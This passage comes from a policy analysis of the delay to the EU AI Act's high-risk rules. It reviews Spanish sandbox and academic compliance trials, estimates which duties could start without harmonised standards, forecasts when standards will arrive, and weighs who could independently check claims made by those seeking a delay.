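6. Compare the harm of waiting with the harm of starting early. Companies know their costs. Employers, courts, equality bodies and data protection authorities each know something about the people whom AI systems treat unfairly, but nobody has put this together. The checker should also ask which harms someone can undo later.
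7. Find the parts of the duty that can start now. Anyone can list the duties from the legal text. An engineer then has to say, for each one, whether it depends on the missing item.

If companies can lawfully comply without the missing item, its arrival date matters less, and the decision whether to delay depends mainly on costs, harms and whether the rules can partly take effect.

### Trials without finished standards

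Several groups tried to assess AI systems against the Act's requirements in 2025 and 2026, while most of the standards were unfinished. Their results are the best available evidence on whether anyone could comply.

Spain ran the largest trial as a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop or test a system under an authority's supervision. The *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, published by AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, describes how officials chose twelve high-risk systems from 41 proposals and appointed 40 independent experts to advise the companies. The systems came from six sectors, including biometrics, employment and healthcare products. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the companies went through simulated conformity assessments, which covered risk management, data traceability,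 human oversight and technical measures such as robustness, error rates and demographic bias. The companies worked from draft guides, which AESIA later published as thirteen technical guides, two introductory ones and a checklist tool.

Eleven systems had completed Spain's AI sandbox by 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the rules' original start date, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Companies of different sizes could therefore work through all the requirements with provisional guidance. But these companies had volunteered and had expert help that most others would not get. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* also describes the sandbox as a "theoretical" test environment. The ministry's announcement omits pass or fail results, costs and the reason the twelfth system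 dropped out. The Spanish authorities probably had the best evidence in Europe about readiness while legislators were negotiating the delay, and a checker should have asked them for it.

Other trials were smaller but were reported in more detail. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sorted the Act's duties into eleven groups and broke each into concrete checks. Some checks are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system, and others are tests, such as attacking it. They took the checks from existing ISO standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and scientific papers, then tried them on software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by the Swedish truck maker Scania.

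The Scania engineers had already done some of what the checks call for. They had tested early models under heavy simulated network traffic and with synthetic attacks. Other results list work still to be done, such as adding a simpler backup for when the model fails. The researchers gave no overall verdict. Their trial is good evidence that engineers can turn vague duties into a work plan without harmonised standards, but it can't show whether an authority would accept the result.

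The trial by Autischer and colleagues, who assessed their own emotion-recognition software, shows why a checker should ask for more than a reported accuracy figure. The documents for the original model gave an accuracy of about 54 per cent in choosing between four emotions. The researchers had to run the model to find that its average confidence was about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a blind guess. The rebuilt model reached 68 per cent accuracy and 79 per cent confidence, but it was right only 46 per cent of the time for people over 70. The researchers accepted this because they found no more data and older people were not the main audience for the artwork that used the software. They also accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups. Another assessor might have rejected both results, and a standard could settle such disagreements.

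*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot within an EU-funded sandbox project. An outside tester examined an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps companies write data protection assessments. The tester used a public benchmark for resistance to manipulative prompts and a purpose-built test of how well the chatbot completed the assessments in different languages. The chatbot was vulnerable to a "non-trivial" share of the benchmark's attacks, and the results went into the official report on the pilot. The pilot covered only a few of the Act's concerns. The researchers warn that a provider who influences the choice of tests can make a system look good by leaving some out. They therefore record which tests the parties chose, so that the authority can see what nobody tested.

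These trials are evidence against the claim that assessment was impossible without standards. They don't show how much results would vary between assessors, because no published result compares two teams that judged the same system separately. An authority could test this cheaply by giving one hiring tool to three assessors. If they agreed, the missing standard would matter less than companies feared.

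More sandboxes would also help. Every member state must have one by August 2027, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only five countries setting theirs up, four that intended to, and sixteen that had not announced plans.

### Duties that could start before the standards

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these by main purpose and found that 40 require a process, such as running a risk management system, and 20 require a document. Only 27 deal directly with a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data.

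The last column of the table is a separate judgement about which requirements could start without a standard, which the paper does not cover. It is based on whether a company would need an agreed threshold to know what to do.

| Subject | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documents | Possible in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | Mostly, but "acceptable" risk is undefined |
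| Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 | Partly, since "representative" data is undefined |
| Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Information for users of the system | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Mostly |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Partly, without agreed thresholds |

The subjects marked "yes" account for 30 of the 87 requirements, about a third. The paper's categories are only a rough guide to readiness. Human oversight, for example, is mostly AI-specific, but a company can build a stop button without a standard. The risk management duties are all processes, but a company still has to decide how much risk is too much. The raters were AI specialists at the same institution, and they agreed least on which requirements were AI-specific. Most of the paper's researchers work for Siemens,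 which has an interest in how regulators apply the Act.

### Could the high-risk rules have applied in August 2026?

Here are the seven steps applied to the claim that they could not.

1. What was missing? On 2 August 2026 the Official Journal contained no harmonised standard for the AI Act. Many member states had not named their authorities, so they could not designate notified bodies either. These parts of the claim were true.
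2. Did the law need it? For most stand-alone systems it did not, but without standards biometric systems needed a notified body that might not exist. AI in products was not due until August 2027, so a claim about August 2026 cannot support a delay for it.
3. Who controlled delivery, and who gained? CEN and CENELEC controlled the standards, the Commission controlled its guidelines and the common specifications, and member states controlled the authorities. Companies gained time. The others avoided the embarrassment of a law that began while their own work was unfinished, so none of them had a strong reason to argue against a delay.
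4. Was anyone already complying? Nobody could have an official verdict before the rules began. Eleven systems had completed the Spanish programme, and their files would show how close they came.
5. When would the missing items arrive? The standards on bias and cybersecurity had not reached a public enquiry, so a full set was unlikely before late 2027. A delay of a few months would have achieved little.
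6. Which harm was greater? The Commission's own figures imply that companies would save at most €91 million to €272 million over sixteen months. No one estimated the harm to the people these systems judge, but a checker can work out how much harm would outweigh the saving. If an unfair decision costs a person €1,000 on average, the rules would have had to prevent between 91,000 and 272,000 such decisions in that time. That is one for every 1,700 to 5,000 people in the EU.
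7. What could have started? Documentation, logging, instructions for users and most of human oversight could have.

The break-even figure is not absurdly high, given how many people apply for jobs and loans, but no one has the data to say whether the rules would have reached it. It also depends on the assumed €1,000 per decision. At €5,000, the rules would have had to prevent only a fifth as many. A checker can still use the calculation to see what data to look for, such as error rates in hiring tools and the number of applicants they screen.

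On this evidence, the claim was true for biometric providers who could not find an assessor. It was true for the others only in a weaker sense, because they could not be sure they had done enough on matters such as bias and robustness. Many may have needed guidance more than time. In the European Commission's September 2025 survey, 72 per cent of the companies said the most helpful thing the Commission could do was provide a single platform for guidance and tools.

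A narrower postponement would have fitted these facts better. Legislators could have started the duties that need no threshold in August 2026, suspended fines for choices that a later standard might contradict, and delayed only the outside check for biometric systems. The best argument against this is that it is complicated. A small company would have had to work out which duties applied when, and engineers generally prefer to redesign a product once. These are good reasons to group the duties into two or three stages, but weak reasons to delay them all.

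### Will a standard due in 2027 slip again?

Suppose that next summer companies ask for another delay because the risk management standard, prEN 18228, will not be available when the rules for stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027. An outside party could use the committee's history to make several forecasts of when the Commission will cite the standard.

| Basis of the forecast | Citation | Compared with 2 December 2027 |
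|---|---|---|
| The committee's target of late 2026, plus three months for the Commission | By March 2027 | Eight months early |
| Start of the public enquiry in May 2026, at the pace of the quality management standard | About the end of April 2027 | Seven months early |
| End of German comments on 11 November 2026, at the same pace | Early August 2027 | Four months early |
| The committee's overall progress since 2023 | 2029 | More than a year late |

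The committee will almost certainly miss its own target, because the German standards body was still collecting comments in November 2026. The August forecast is probably the best of the four. The quality management standard was cited 265 days after its enquiry ended. If the risk management standard takes as long, counting from 11 November 2026, it will be cited on 3 August 2027. It would have to take about 45 per cent longer to miss the start of the rules.

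The 2029 forecast comes from the committee's record of missed targets. In May 2023 the drafters had 23 months until their deadline. In September 2025, 28 months later, they were still about 14 months from their new target, only nine months closer. At that rate the last 14 months of work would take another 44. This forecast is probably too pessimistic, since the committee spent much of the early period adapting to a law that legislators had not finished, and it delivered the quality management standard when it had said it would. But the record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes everything will go to plan.

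The other steps also count against another delay. A provider of hiring software can lawfully comply without the risk management standard. Small Business Standards leads the working group, and its members would benefit from having the text. The Scania checks show that companies can build a risk management process from existing international standards, although those standards were not written for the Act.

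The planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still in development in October 2026. If it moves at the pace of the quality management standard, it will probably be unfinished when the rules begin. That gives the Commission a year's warning, enough time to start on common specifications for data and bias. If the Commission does nothing and then cites the missing standard as a reason for delay, a checker should say that the gap was avoidable.

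### Who could do the checking

A good checker understands the technology, can see unpublished drafts and company records, gains nothing from the answer and has some power to make people respond. No existing body meets all four conditions.

| Possible checker | Expertise | Access | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Strong on AI and its standards | Good within the Commission | Weak, because it belongs to the Commission | Advice only |
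| The AI Act's scientific panel | Strong, mainly on general-purpose models | Through the AI Office | Members must be independent of AI providers, but the Commission selects them | Can alert the AI Office to risks, with no task of reviewing delays |
| European Court of Auditors | Strong on public spending and management, limited on AI | Treaty right to records of EU institutions and recipients of EU money | Strong | Reports are not binding |
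| European Ombudsman | Strong on procedure, limited on AI | Can inspect the Commission's files | Strong | Recommendations are not binding |
| UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Strong on testing advanced models | Depends on agreements with developers | Outside the EU, but part of their own governments | None in the EU |
| Science academies | Broad, because they can recruit specialists | Only what others give them | Fairly strong | None, unless a law gives their findings weight |
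| Private auditors | Strong on inspecting companies | By contract | Weak if they sell compliance services | None over legislation |

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, could start fastest because the Commission has already reviewed the drafts and the centre's scientists would not need new access. But the centre would have to judge the Commission's own conduct, since the Commission was late with its guidelines and declined to write common specifications. The UK and US institutes would be useful for checking a different claim, that nobody can reliably test a model for dangerous abilities, but they could add little on whether a European committee will finish a document.

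The European Court of Auditors can examine how CEN and CENELEC spend their EU grants, including any that cover AI standards. Its audits usually take more than a year, so it is better suited to judging a past delay than a current claim.

The Ombudswoman has shown how an outsider can examine the way such proposals are prepared. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent laws, including an earlier omnibus that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability. The Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on that omnibus, and had not properly justified departing from normal procedure. The inquiry did not cover the AI proposal, which also lacked an impact assessment. The Ombudswoman can check whether the Commission followed its rules and kept records, but not whether a robustness standard needs another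 year.

A small panel chosen by science academies would probably be best placed to check a readiness claim, if it had a legal right to see the drafts and progress records the Commission already sees. The panel would have to report to Parliament and the Council before they vote. Private auditors could give evidence about the supply of assessors, as long as they disclose what they would earn from an earlier start. Congress did something similar in 1970, when it made the National Academy of Sciences' findings part of its test for giving carmakers more time.

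### Design choices for future delays

Legislators can make checks easier by deciding in the original law what happens if something is late.

An outside party first has to decide who must prove what. The claimant should bear the burden of proof for facts it holds, such as its test results and spending. It would be unfair to ask a small company to prove that no assessor in Europe has free capacity, so authorities should supply facts about the whole market. When the Commission proposes a delay, it should have to explain why its own remedies, such as common specifications, were not enough.

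The standards bodies could make many readiness claims easy to check by publishing each draft's stage, every past target date, the number of unresolved comments and the number of active drafters. They could do this without naming anyone. An outsider could then see a delay developing a year ahead and ask the Commission to act, without having to piece the dates together from newsletters.

Extra time should depend on effort where a company can show it. Providers of biometric systems, for example, could be required to complete their technical file by a fixed date and apply to a notified body within three months of the first such body being designated. A law on AI could also set a date by which the assessor must have the full file, which the 2023 extension for medical devices did not do.

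An automatic fallback would take effect if a standard was missing six months before the start date. For example, providers that followed the latest public draft, with corrections from the Commission, could get a presumption of conformity for two years. A fallback looser than the expected standard would give companies on the committee a reason to stall, while a much stricter one would penalize companies that played no part in the delay. A fallback slightly stricter than the draft would encourage companies to finish the standard without making compliance unreasonable.

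A limit on repeated delays is the hardest to enforce, because Parliament and the Council can always pass another law. A rule could still require that any second delay cover only named duties, last no more than a year and come with a published check by an outside party, so that legislators who ignored the rule would have to do so openly.

### Objections

A check by eight people working for three months at €10,000 a month each would cost €240,000, less than half of one per cent of the lowest yearly saving the Commission attributed to the high-risk delay. Companies would also have to collect records, which would burden small firms most, so the checker should ask only a sample of companies.

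A stronger objection is that an outside review takes too long. Requests for delay often come shortly before the deadline, when a three-month review is itself a reason to postpone. A review that started automatically when a standards body missed a target would finish long before legislators had to decide. CEN and CENELEC, for example, had reported delays fourteen months before the Commission proposed to move the dates.

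Interested parties could also capture the checker. Few people understand AI standards well, and many of them sit on JTC 21, work for companies subject to the rules or sell compliance services. Members from outside the field, such as statisticians and specialists in medical or aviation safety, would help, as would letting people who would lose from a delay reply to the draft report.

Forecasts will often be wrong. Those for a single standard have ranged from March 2027 to 2029. The checker should therefore publish a range and its method, and later compare its forecasts with what happened. Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If a standard will probably be two to nine months late and the law does not require that standard, legislators can keep the law's date without knowing which forecast is right.

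A formal check might also encourage more requests for delay, because companies and governments will use an official way to ask for extra time. A favourable report gives a delay more authority than a lobbyist's letter does, so a check on AI rules could make some delays easier to obtain, including some that are justified.
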